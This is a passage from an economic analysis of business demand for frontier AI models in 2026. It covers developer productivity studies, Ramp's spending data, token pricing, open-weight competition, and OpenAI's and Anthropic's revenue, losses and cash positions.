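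A firm that buys agents also has to decide how much to use them. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026 and found that engineers made about 10% more commits when they used twice as many tokens as usual. A full-time developer at $100 an hour costs about $17,300 a month. If half of the extra output is worth having, doubling the $856 bill adds $865 of value, which just covers the extra cost. Doubling it again costs another $1,712 and adds about $950. On these figures, a sensible firm would stop raising its token budget after the first doubling, even if every developer liked the agent.

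Engineers choose how much to use agents, so the 10% may not be the effect of spending more. Commits also leave out research and planning. Still, the calculation shows how spending per developer could level off at current prices without anyone cancelling. A better model would raise the limit on spending if it made each token more useful.

### Felt and measured benefits

Dubach notes that the developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. For example, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a job with AI would have thought the job would take about 149 minutes without it, when it would actually have taken 100.

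Work may feel faster because it is less tiring. In the JetBrains survey, 51% of technical staff who evaluated coding agents said the agents reduced their mental load, though 31% said the opposite. Developers may also truthfully report saving time while creating more work than they save for their colleagues. More than half of those who answered had handled work from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them 1.6 hours a week on average. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In data on 22,000 developers cited in *Vibe Coding* (2026), review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

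Measurements can also understate AI's benefits. In 89% of the JetBrains evaluations, staff had used the agent for something other than coding, such as analyzing data or planning, and much of that work never becomes a commit. In about 59%, staff said that part of the week's value was experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". This could be investment or waste, and token counts don't show which.

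Benefits that users feel can support demand for a long time when the users pay for the service themselves, or when the price is too low for anyone to check whether it is worth paying, but they are a weaker support for large token bills. A company with 500 developers at $856 a month each spends $5.1 million a year, and its finance department will want evidence of the benefits. Agarwal and colleagues recount that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet". If many firms reached that conclusion in the same budget season, spending could fall quickly while surveys still showed satisfied users.

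A measured benefit doesn't guarantee sales for a particular supplier. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced it would end most of its engineers' Claude Code licenses and told them to move to Copilot CLI. Anthropic lost those sales even though Microsoft's demand for agents had not fallen.

### How long the findings last

The customer-support study appeared in a leading economics journal in 2025, when the model it tested was already several generations old. METR's finding of a slowdown lost much of its relevance within a year. Even Microsoft's data end in April 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra. In a more recent estimate, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. The estimate is personal, and some colleagues disagree with it. It starts from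 Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes the new code was as good as the old.

An old finding of no benefit is therefore weak evidence about current agents. But old findings of gains don't guarantee that buying AI today is worth the money, because costs change too. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the token bill per developer grew twentyfold in nine months while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. After three new Claude models came out, AI users there did not visibly improve more than colleagues who weren't using AI. The comparison is imprecise because only 36 developers worked without AI after the last release, but a frontier company would want a clear relative improvement to justify charging more for its next model.

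A gain in a trial may not raise a firm's profit. The saved hours may go to work of little value, another step may limit output, or the firm may still be in the dip of the productivity J-curve. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a randomized trial with 515 fast-growing startups, provides the most encouraging firm-level evidence. Startups that learned how other firms had reorganized around AI found 44% more uses for it and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The treatment was information, so the trial measures the value of knowing where to use AI. The largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to a typical startup's gain. Higher revenue also need not mean higher profit, although the firms' demand for labor did not rise.

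If AI saves every firm in an industry the same amount, competition may also force them to pass most of the savings on to customers through lower prices. A firm that gave up AI would then have higher costs than its rivals, so it might keep paying for AI even though its profits had never risen.

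## Spending records: what businesses buy and which models they choose

If businesses were settling for adequate models, a growing share of their AI spending would go to cheap models, and few would buy new models at higher prices. The best public record of this spending comes from the payment card company Ramp, whose monthly AI Index covers card payments, invoices and bank transfers at more than 85,000 American firms.

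### How much firms spend

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these firms paid for AI in October. What they paid per employee varies enormously:

| Monthly AI spending per employee, 2026 | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm that pays for AI | $14.74 | $15.70 | $16.32 |
| Median of the top 10% | $740 | $813 | $801 |
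| Median of the top 1% | $8,568 | $9,568 | about $10,200 |

The heaviest spenders matter most to frontier companies, because 1% of firms account for 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. New adopters add very little revenue. In September, adoption rose by 0.6 percentage points, or about 510 firms in a sample of 85,000. If those firms each spent as much as the median firm, their combined spending would be less than that of one firm of the same size in the top 1%.

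Total AI spending at Ramp's customers has almost stopped growing. It rose by 1.65% in October and 0.6% in November (Kharazian, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, 2026), which are equivalent to annual growth of 22% and 7%. Spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2% in November while spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5%, so OpenAI was losing share in a nearly flat market. The Thanksgiving holiday probably lowered November's figure, and earlier pauses in adoption among Ramp's customers didn't last. The share of firms paying for AI dipped in June 2025 and stayed at 45% in November 2025 (Ramp, *Business AI adoption flatlines*, 2025), but has since risen by almost 12 points.

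Ramp also tends to revise its newest figures. It first put July's spending per employee at the top 1% at about $7,400, then at about $8,000 after late transactions came in. By November the figure was $9,873, as quoted in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). August's rose from $7,205 to $8,568. The revised figures still show a fall from July to August, but the level in the first report was far too low. November's figures, which show spending per employee down in all three groups, may also be revised upward by spring.

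The sample is also unusual. Ramp says that software startups make up less than 10% of its customers, but that its customers grow faster and adopt technology sooner than most American firms. The top 1% are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so the bias is much worse in the spending totals than in the adoption rate. Even the adoption rate is more than twice the Census Bureau's 25%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

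Ramp's figure of $10,200 a month covers more than the cost of equipping an engineer with AI. It includes rented graphics chips, and a startup that sells an AI product probably has a huge bill per employee because its customers' use is charged to its account. The $856 a month per developer at the software company in the previous section is a better guide to what staff use themselves.

### The whole market and its uses

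Estimates of total business spending are rough. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives three figures for the 2025 market in language model inference. These are $35.1 billion, based on a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic; $42.7 billion, based on Google's token volumes; and $60.4 billion, based on estimates of OpenAI's sales to developers. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide AI spending would grow by 49.5% in 2026, as cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). But Gartner's totals have usually included servers and devices, so they are little help in estimating what firms pay for models.

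Coding is the largest use that anyone has tried to measure. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) cites Menlo's estimate that Anthropic receives 54% of spending on models for coding, and trackers' estimates that Claude Code's annualized revenue was near $15 billion in August. If both are right and cover the same products, businesses and individuals were spending about $28 billion a year on AI for coding.

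That would make Claude Code less than a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $65 billion at the end of July. On Ramp, engineering departments account for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Both figures can be right, because engineers also buy the tokens that run their company's own products. Counting all 72% as spending on coding agents would overstate how much of it depends on programmers and understate how much depends on whether those products sell.

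Engineering spending has slipped since the summer, though engineering token use has kept rising. Customer support has offset some of the decline, rising from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. A few large customers could account for that jump, and Kharazian doubts that support alone can help OpenAI and Anthropic as much as engineering did early in the year.

### Token budgets

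By mid-2026, some companies were spending more on AI than they had planned. The best-documented case is Uber, which used up its annual budget for coding tools in four months. *'AI-pilled' firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026) mentions two more extreme cases. The head of Mercor, a startup, said it was spending more on tokens for its internal agents than on staff, and an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia said that computing cost more than his employees' salaries. Both companies sell to AI developers, so they are hardly typical. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that even the top 1% of companies were then spending less than half an engineer's salary per employee.

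Some companies have responded by steering staff to cheaper models. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, businesses told its economists that they had set company-wide defaults that reduce the use of frontier models, because standard models performed well and cost less. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by the time of the report. Ramp doesn't name the businesses, and the defaults may explain only part of the fall.

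A default of this kind saves only a modest amount. Frontier models accounted for 67.7% of spending and 45% of tokens in September, so they cost about two and a half times as much per token as the others. Moving eight points of token use from frontier to standard models would therefore cut a firm's bill by about 7%. Lower list prices have saved much more. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September.

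SaaStr, a publication for software companies, also attributes the weak summer mainly to price, and notes that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. But Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, so it can't have caused the drop in August and had barely a week to affect the third quarter. The price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced during the summer are a more plausible cause, along with engineers' holidays.

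Agents that ran day and night could increase spending without new staff to direct them. The timing of token use suggests that the heaviest spenders don't yet use agents this way, although SaaStr assumes they do. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sundays accounted for 9.8% of the week's tokens in late 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 14.3% expected if use were even across the week. Sunday use may still have grown, but more slowly than weekday use, and an employee can set several agents to work at once. Even so, most business demand seems to depend on how much AI work employees can start and supervise in a working week.

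Growth also slows as a firm gains experience. A typical firm's AI spending grows by 23.6% a month in its first year and by 6.8% a month by its eighteenth month. Even the lower rate more than doubles spending in a year. But total spending can still be almost flat, because it depends so heavily on the top 1%.

### Whether experienced firms choose cheaper models

Kharazian argues that firms shift their AI spending toward frontier models over time, rather than moving to lightweight models to cut their bills. He defines frontier models as those priced above $15 per million output tokens. When a firm first spends $100 on AI in a month, 25.2% of its AI spending goes to these models. By month 21, the share is 64%.

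This is good evidence against the simplest version of the adequate-quality argument, in which buyers try the best model and then find that a cheap one is good enough. But firms in their twenty-first month must have started by early 2025. Since then, coding agents have spread and Anthropic has introduced a more expensive class of model, so the frontier share might have risen even if experience made no difference. Comparing new and experienced firms in the same month would separate the effect of experience from the effect of these market changes.

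The share of spending also overstates how much firms use expensive models. In September, Ramp's customers sent more than half of their tokens to cheaper models but spent two thirds of their money on frontier ones. People can cite the same bills as evidence that cheap models are good enough for most work or that firms pay for quality.

### What lower prices have done to spending

For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter and checked many of their results against firms' use of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models. Mert Demirer also co-wrote the GitHub study in the previous section.

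They found that the price of performance equal to the best 2023 models had fallen about a thousandfold. Yet the average price paid per token had hardly changed, because customers kept moving to better models. This suggests that buyers in 2025 used price cuts to get higher quality rather than to pay less per token.

The 41% fall on Ramp in 2026 looks like a break with that pattern, but some of it may come from how agents work. An agent repeatedly sends the model the same instructions and files, and suppliers charge far less for text they have already processed and stored. A firm whose agents reuse more text pays a lower average price even if it never changes models.

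Demirer and colleagues estimated price elasticity using the fact that several companies often host the same model at different prices. When one host cut its price by 10%, the number of tokens it sold rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase came from rival hosts of the same model, so total market use must have risen by less. The researchers conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. Their method relies on day-to-day changes, so it misses demand from products that take developers months to build once tokens are cheap enough.

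Ramp's October figures support the same conclusion. The average token price fell by 21% in a month while spending rose by 1.65%, so token use must have grown by about 29%. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 1.1. Some of the growth surely came from better models and new uses, so the true elasticity would be lower. The commentator whoisnnamdi also estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one from OpenRouter data in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

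### Cheap open-weight models

Buyers on the OpenRouter platform use and spend more on closed models, even though open-weight models would suit anyone who wants adequate quality at the lowest price. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30%. Nagle and Yue, using the same platform, found that closed models had 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, although open models typically matched their test scores within months.

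Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers had switched to open models whenever these were both cheaper and better on tests, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, saving customers across the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or distrust of foreign suppliers might explain why customers didn't switch, but they could not separate these explanations. They also assume that test scores measure what buyers want. Some buyers who seemed to overpay may have been paying for reliability on long jobs, which short tests measure badly.

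Open-weight models remain a small business in late 2026, receiving about 1% of AI spending on Ramp. That figure leaves out firms that download a model and run it on their own chips. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at the 5.8% of AI buyers that used platforms hosting such models in June. These firms spent a median of $248 per employee, 23 times as much as the typical buyer, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were adding cheap models to expensive ones. The clearest named case of a company changing suppliers is Microsoft, which moved its engineers from Claude Code to its own tool, not to an open-weight model.

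Kharazian thinks open-weight models matter mainly because they limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, much as a budget airline holds down fares on routes where it carries few passengers. In the July report on Chinese models, he took the lack of broad price cuts as a sign that the American companies were not losing business. Both companies cut prices within about two months. By his test, the pressure on them had increased, but open models may not have been the cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other and their costs may have fallen.

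The newest open models are stronger competitors. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale and Amazon's Ergo is about six. Ergo came out on December 1, too late to appear in any of these spending records. Because Amazon is American, Ergo may also win over firms that avoided open models because most of the good ones were Chinese.

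### Revenue from new models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less, according to figures from its prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026). This suggests that buyers want new models, since many would probably have stayed with last year's if they had found them good enough. A company with such customers has to keep training new models or lose revenue to competitors that do.

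The figure doesn't show that customers pay more for the improvement. Suppliers retire old models and make new ones the default in their apps, so a subscriber may change models without noticing. New models can also be cheaper. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, down from $25 for earlier generations of Opus, and it scored 89.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro, compared with 79.2% for Opus 5. A customer who wants only the lowest price per task would switch to Opus 5.5 just as quickly as one who wants the best code.

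A better test is whether businesses buy a new model that costs more. Anthropic's Fable 5 went on sale in June at $50, twice the usual Opus price, and Ramp called its adoption mediocre. That fits the adequate-quality explanation, but two other things held Fable 5 back. An export order took it off the market for almost three weeks just after its release, and it scored only about one point higher on SWE-bench Pro than Opus 5, which followed soon after. Buyers might still pay double for a model that scored ten points higher.

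Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took use away from older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 attracted a lot of use without immediately reducing use of other models. The Google and xAI models were low-priced, which suggests that in 2025 a cheap new model could add more to total token use than a better version of an expensive one, though not necessarily more to revenue.

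### How fast spending moves

OpenRouter is the best place to see buyers change models, because its customers can switch by editing a line of code. The ten models that led in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Buyers there still switch quickly. Google's Neon was gaining share within about two weeks of its release in late November, Forlini reports. But OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the inference market in 2025, and its users are mostly developers who chose it because they wanted to switch easily. Large companies with yearly contracts and security reviews move more slowly.

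Ramp's customers, who mostly buy directly, still shift quickly between AI providers. Anthropic did not pass OpenAI in the share of firms paying for its services until April, when it led by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Between late September and late October, shortly after Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic's share of weekly token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. The weekly numbers overstate the change, though. They imply that Anthropic's token sales rose by 28% in four weeks, whereas Kharazian's figure for October as a whole is 0.5%. The share of firms paying SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October alone.

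In the Azure data, most firms that used more than one model still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. A supplier can therefore lose most of a customer's spending if the customer starts to favor another model, even if the customer never cancels.

### Which tasks buyers pay extra for

Programmers on OpenRouter used expensive models close to the frontier, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Kharazian expects customer support to rely on fast, cheap models too, which would limit how much its growth helps frontier companies. Generating images and video costs more than generating text. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) lists two companies that specialize in image and video generation, Higgsfield and Runway, among Ramp's fastest-growing suppliers, though their customers still use it mainly for marketing. The list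 also includes DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and TypeSafe AI, whose inexpensive Jev model reached 1% of firms within a month.

The cost of a mistake explains much of this pattern. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 85%, at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose a task costs $1 with Opus 5.5 and 10 cents with Ergo. For 1,000 tasks, a firm has three options:

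| Choice of model | Cost of models | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo for everything | $100 | 650 |
| Opus 5.5 for everything | $1,000 | 850 |
| Ergo first, then Opus 5.5 for the 350 failures | $450 | 850 |

Opus 5.5 costs $900 more than Ergo and avoids 200 failures, or $4.50 per failure avoided. A developer who costs $100 an hour costs the firm that much in less than three minutes, so a firm that needs a person to find and repair each failure should pay for Opus 5.5. A firm may lose nothing by using Ergo if the failures are harmless, such as clumsy sentences in translated product reviews.

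The third option, which is the dangerous one for Anthropic, assumes that software can detect every failure and that Opus 5.5 can do everything Ergo can. The firm then gets the same 850 results for less than half the price, and Anthropic's revenue from the firm falls by 65%. Programming suits this method better than most work because developers already write automatic tests for their code. The tests miss some mistakes, and long projects are harder to check than short tasks. Still, programming brings frontier companies more money than any other use, and it is one of the easiest to split between a cheap model and an expensive one.

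## Company accounts: revenue, costs and cash at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ramp's records cover only some American firms, whereas the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic cover all their paying customers worldwide, as well as the companies' spending. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public, although those for the third quarter are unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its accounts from figures that it gave investors and that journalists then obtained.

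### Revenue by quarter

| Billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Added since the previous quarter | Growth of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | | |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 67% |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 7.8 | 75% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 48% |

OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2026 come from *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Its third-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's figures come from its filing, as summarized in Sacra's *Anthropic*. For the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI's figure is calculated from the 35.7% growth reported in *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试* (2026), by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, and Anthropic's by subtracting the first nine months from the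 year's total of $4.6 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, slightly above the 45% in early press reports, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Together, the two companies added more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, even though the third includes the summer holidays. This suggests that customers as a whole were not reaching the limit of what they wanted to buy, although combined growth slowed from 75% to 48%. Part of the change was a shift between the two companies, with Anthropic's share of the added revenue falling from 87% to 62%.

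Google is the biggest omission from this total. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in the third quarter (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*), but that revenue includes both rent for computing capacity and sales of Google's own Gemini models. Anthropic rents some of that capacity, so when a firm pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for chips, the same money appears in both companies' revenue. Adding Google Cloud to the table would therefore count some demand twice.

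### Sales through cloud companies

Many firms buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic books such sales gross, which means it records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. OpenAI books some of them net, so it would record only $80 of revenue on those. Either way, the AI company keeps $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

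The difference between the two companies' methods of calculating revenue caused a scare this autumn. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Ten days later the figure was $50 billion. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies, and had not lost any customers. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September, so the two companies were then about level by that method.

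Gross booking raises a company's reported revenue but doesn't change its profit in dollars. If it added 40% to OpenAI's revenue in both the second and third quarters, the combined growth of the two companies would still be 48%, but OpenAI's third-quarter loss would be 78% of revenue instead of 109%.

### How the companies annualize revenue

Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying the past 28 days' usage charges by 13 and a month's subscription fees by 12, then adding the two. Usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so most of the annualized figure depends on how much customers used its services in the latest four weeks. OpenAI uses a similar method, if Landymore is right.

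The shorter the period, the more an unusual day matters. Suppose that a company sells $10 million of usage every day of the year, and that one day a customer runs a single large job that costs another $10 million:

| Period that includes the large job | Revenue in the period | Multiplied by | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $20 million | 365 | $7,300 million |
| 28 days | $290 million | 13 | $3,770 million |
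| 91 days | $920 million | 4 | $3,680 million |
| The whole year | $3,660 million | 1 | $3,660 million |

Annualizing the one day's revenue gives twice the true figure, while using all 28 days gives a figure only 3% too high. But the 28-day method still overstates annual revenue if the whole month was unusually busy. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about 14% in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion. If the extra $10 billion came entirely from usage, customers spent about $770 million more in four weeks of October than in the last four weeks of September. The five largest customers spent an average of about $1.1 billion every four weeks in the third quarter, so they could have caused the entire increase by using 70% more.

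Kharazian's figures add to the doubt, because Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic in October than in September. Either the growth came from customers unlike Ramp's, such as very large companies and firms abroad, or Ramp will revise its figure upward, as it often does.

The method can also make demand look too weak. If office use halves for ten days around Christmas, usage over 28 days falls by 18%, and the usage part of annualized revenue falls with it, although no customer has left. Anthropic cautions that holidays can affect the figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company has verified the internal data used to calculate it.

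### OpenAI's stall

OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, when it was about 20% below plan. This implies a plan of around $62 billion, which would have required growth of about 12% a month over those two months.

Quarterly revenue will keep rising at first even if sales stall. OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but its sales grew so fast that by the end of September they were running at $12.5 billion a quarter. If they stay at that rate through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue, even though sales won't have grown since September. Revenue wouldn't be flat from one quarter to the next until the first quarter of 2027.

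OpenAI responded to the report of a stall by pointing out that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. That growth came before the stall, so it doesn't rebut the report, but it helps show where revenue was coming from. Businesses and consumers each contributed about half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If total annualized revenue grew by 70% over the quarter, as Mills reported, then business revenue rose from roughly $12.5 billion to $25 billion and consumer revenue from roughly $17 billion to $25 billion. Both had been growing quickly, so two quite different markets would have had to reach a limit to demand at about the same time.

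The *Journal*'s sources mainly blame GPT-6.2 for the stall. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 during the stall, so a bad reception can't explain why growth stopped before then. The published figures cover only the end of September and the end of November, so revenue could have grown in October and fallen back once customers had tried the new model.

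Competition fits the timing better, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about a week before the flat period began. If OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't change in October, the two companies' combined figure still rose by about 8% that month, from $121 billion to $131 billion, so the market had not reached a plateau. There is no comparable Anthropic figure for November yet. Ramp's customers moved spending from OpenAI to Anthropic in November but hardly raised their total, so the only evidence for a wider slowdown comes from that month.

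OpenAI's own price cuts may have contributed too. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, attributes the strong third quarter partly to "aggressive price cuts". A price cut can attract new customers for a few months, but it also lowers what existing customers pay for the same usage. A customer who uses 20% more tokens at a 17% lower price pays about the same as before. This could be what insiders mean when they say that customers have not raised their spending. The timing also fits, because OpenAI introduced the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol just as the flat period began.

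OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which disappointed some shareholders, and the *Journal* reported that business customers were becoming cautious and moving work to cheap Chinese models. After OpenAI released new models in July, revenue grew by almost half in one quarter. Customers who had all the AI they wanted would not have responded so strongly. They can't have spent much on the Chinese models, since open-weight models receive only about 1% of AI spending on Ramp.

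OpenAI's revenue therefore most likely stalled because it lost business to rivals, and lower prices made this worse. A general limit to demand would be much more plausible if it turns out that Anthropic's revenue was also flat in November and December.

### OpenAI's losses and cash

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell as a share of revenue from 150% to 109%. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the third-quarter loss to $13.5 billion.

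The improvement since the spring depends on revenue growth, and two quarters of flat revenue would undo much of it. Excluding share-based pay, OpenAI's costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third. If costs kept rising by that amount each quarter while revenue stayed at $12.5 billion, the adjusted loss would be $12.5 billion (100% of revenue) in the fourth quarter and $16.6 billion (133%) in the quarter after that.

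Research accounts for most of OpenAI's losses. In the first quarter, its gross margin was 39%, down from 42% in 2025. That left about $2.2 billion after the direct cost of serving customers, but it spent $8.6 billion on research and development. 虎嗅网's figures imply that without this spending, its operating loss would have been about $0.7 billion instead of $9.3 billion. If revenue leveled off at $12.5 billion a quarter and the margin stayed at 39%, OpenAI would keep about $4.9 billion. That would cover a little over half of the first quarter's research bill, and investors would have to pay for the rest.

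OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash this year. That is more than it had planned and more than its revenue, which will be about $35 billion if the fourth quarter is flat. Cash use differs from the operating loss because paying staff in shares uses no cash, while buying equipment uses cash immediately but reduces profit over several years. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the present rate, or less than 18 months if the rate doubled. OpenAI can therefore survive a flat year, but it could not keep increasing research spending for long without new capital.

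### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were paying nine times as much as they had then. Its third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same period, about 73% of that revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. This is strong evidence that businesses don't settle into a fixed level of use after adopting an AI tool.

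The retention figure is weaker evidence about the last few months. A firm that spent $1,000 a month on a trial in September 2025 and has spent $9,000 a month since March has a retention of 900%, even though its spending has been flat for half a year. The figure is also an average weighted by spending, so a few companies that moved from small trials to large-scale use could raise it far above a typical customer's retention.

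The number of customers who pay at least $100,000 a year grew from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Over 1,900 of them pay at least $1 million, and about 250 pay at least $10 million. Customers paying at least $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion over those twelve months, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year's basic subscription.

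Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, although no single one exceeded 10%. Their combined share fell from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter. Some big buyers build software on Claude and compete with Anthropic's own products. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same business.

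Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months ($1.7 billion to $2.3 billion) came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. If their share was the same in the third quarter and Anthropic had cut them all off at the start of that quarter, its revenue would have grown by 36% to 39% instead of 47%. The slower growth would have looked to outsiders like weaker demand, even though these customers wanted to keep buying.

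At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it had earned in the previous three months, so most customers could cut their spending at short notice. But Anthropic owes its compute suppliers about $70.7 billion over the following year, regardless of sales.

### Anthropic's costs and outlook

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is weak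 evidence about demand because nearly all of it arose from Anthropic's convertible notes rising in value with the company.

The margin fell mainly because Anthropic needed more compute than it had under contract. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on capacity rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Total spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 78% in a quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic would not have paid extra for capacity if it had idle chips, so combined demand from its customers and researchers must have exceeded its supply. It is less clear whether the shortage held back sales, because Anthropic also lowered its prices, which is unusual in a shortage. The price cuts and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million. Revenue would have grown by 52% without them if customers had used just as much, so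 the reductions explain little of the slowdown in growth from 144% to 47%.

Despite the operating loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Before it went public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic's customers currently pay for its research, so if revenue stopped growing, the research budget would stop growing too, but investors would not immediately have to cover a shortfall, as they would at OpenAI.

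In its filing, Anthropic warns that growth in its annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply. The third quarter was the first on record in which it added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion after $6.8 billion, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The firm calculates that revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if each quarter's growth rate were about a third of the previous one's, as it was in the third quarter, but at least $193 billion at any of the past growth rates it measured. In the slower case, quarterly growth would drop to 15%, 5% and less than 2%, and annualized revenue would level off at around $84 billion. Anthropic had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, so it will pass that ceiling before the end of the year if business stays anywhere near as good as it was that month.

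## Investment: how weaker demand would reach the builders of frontier models

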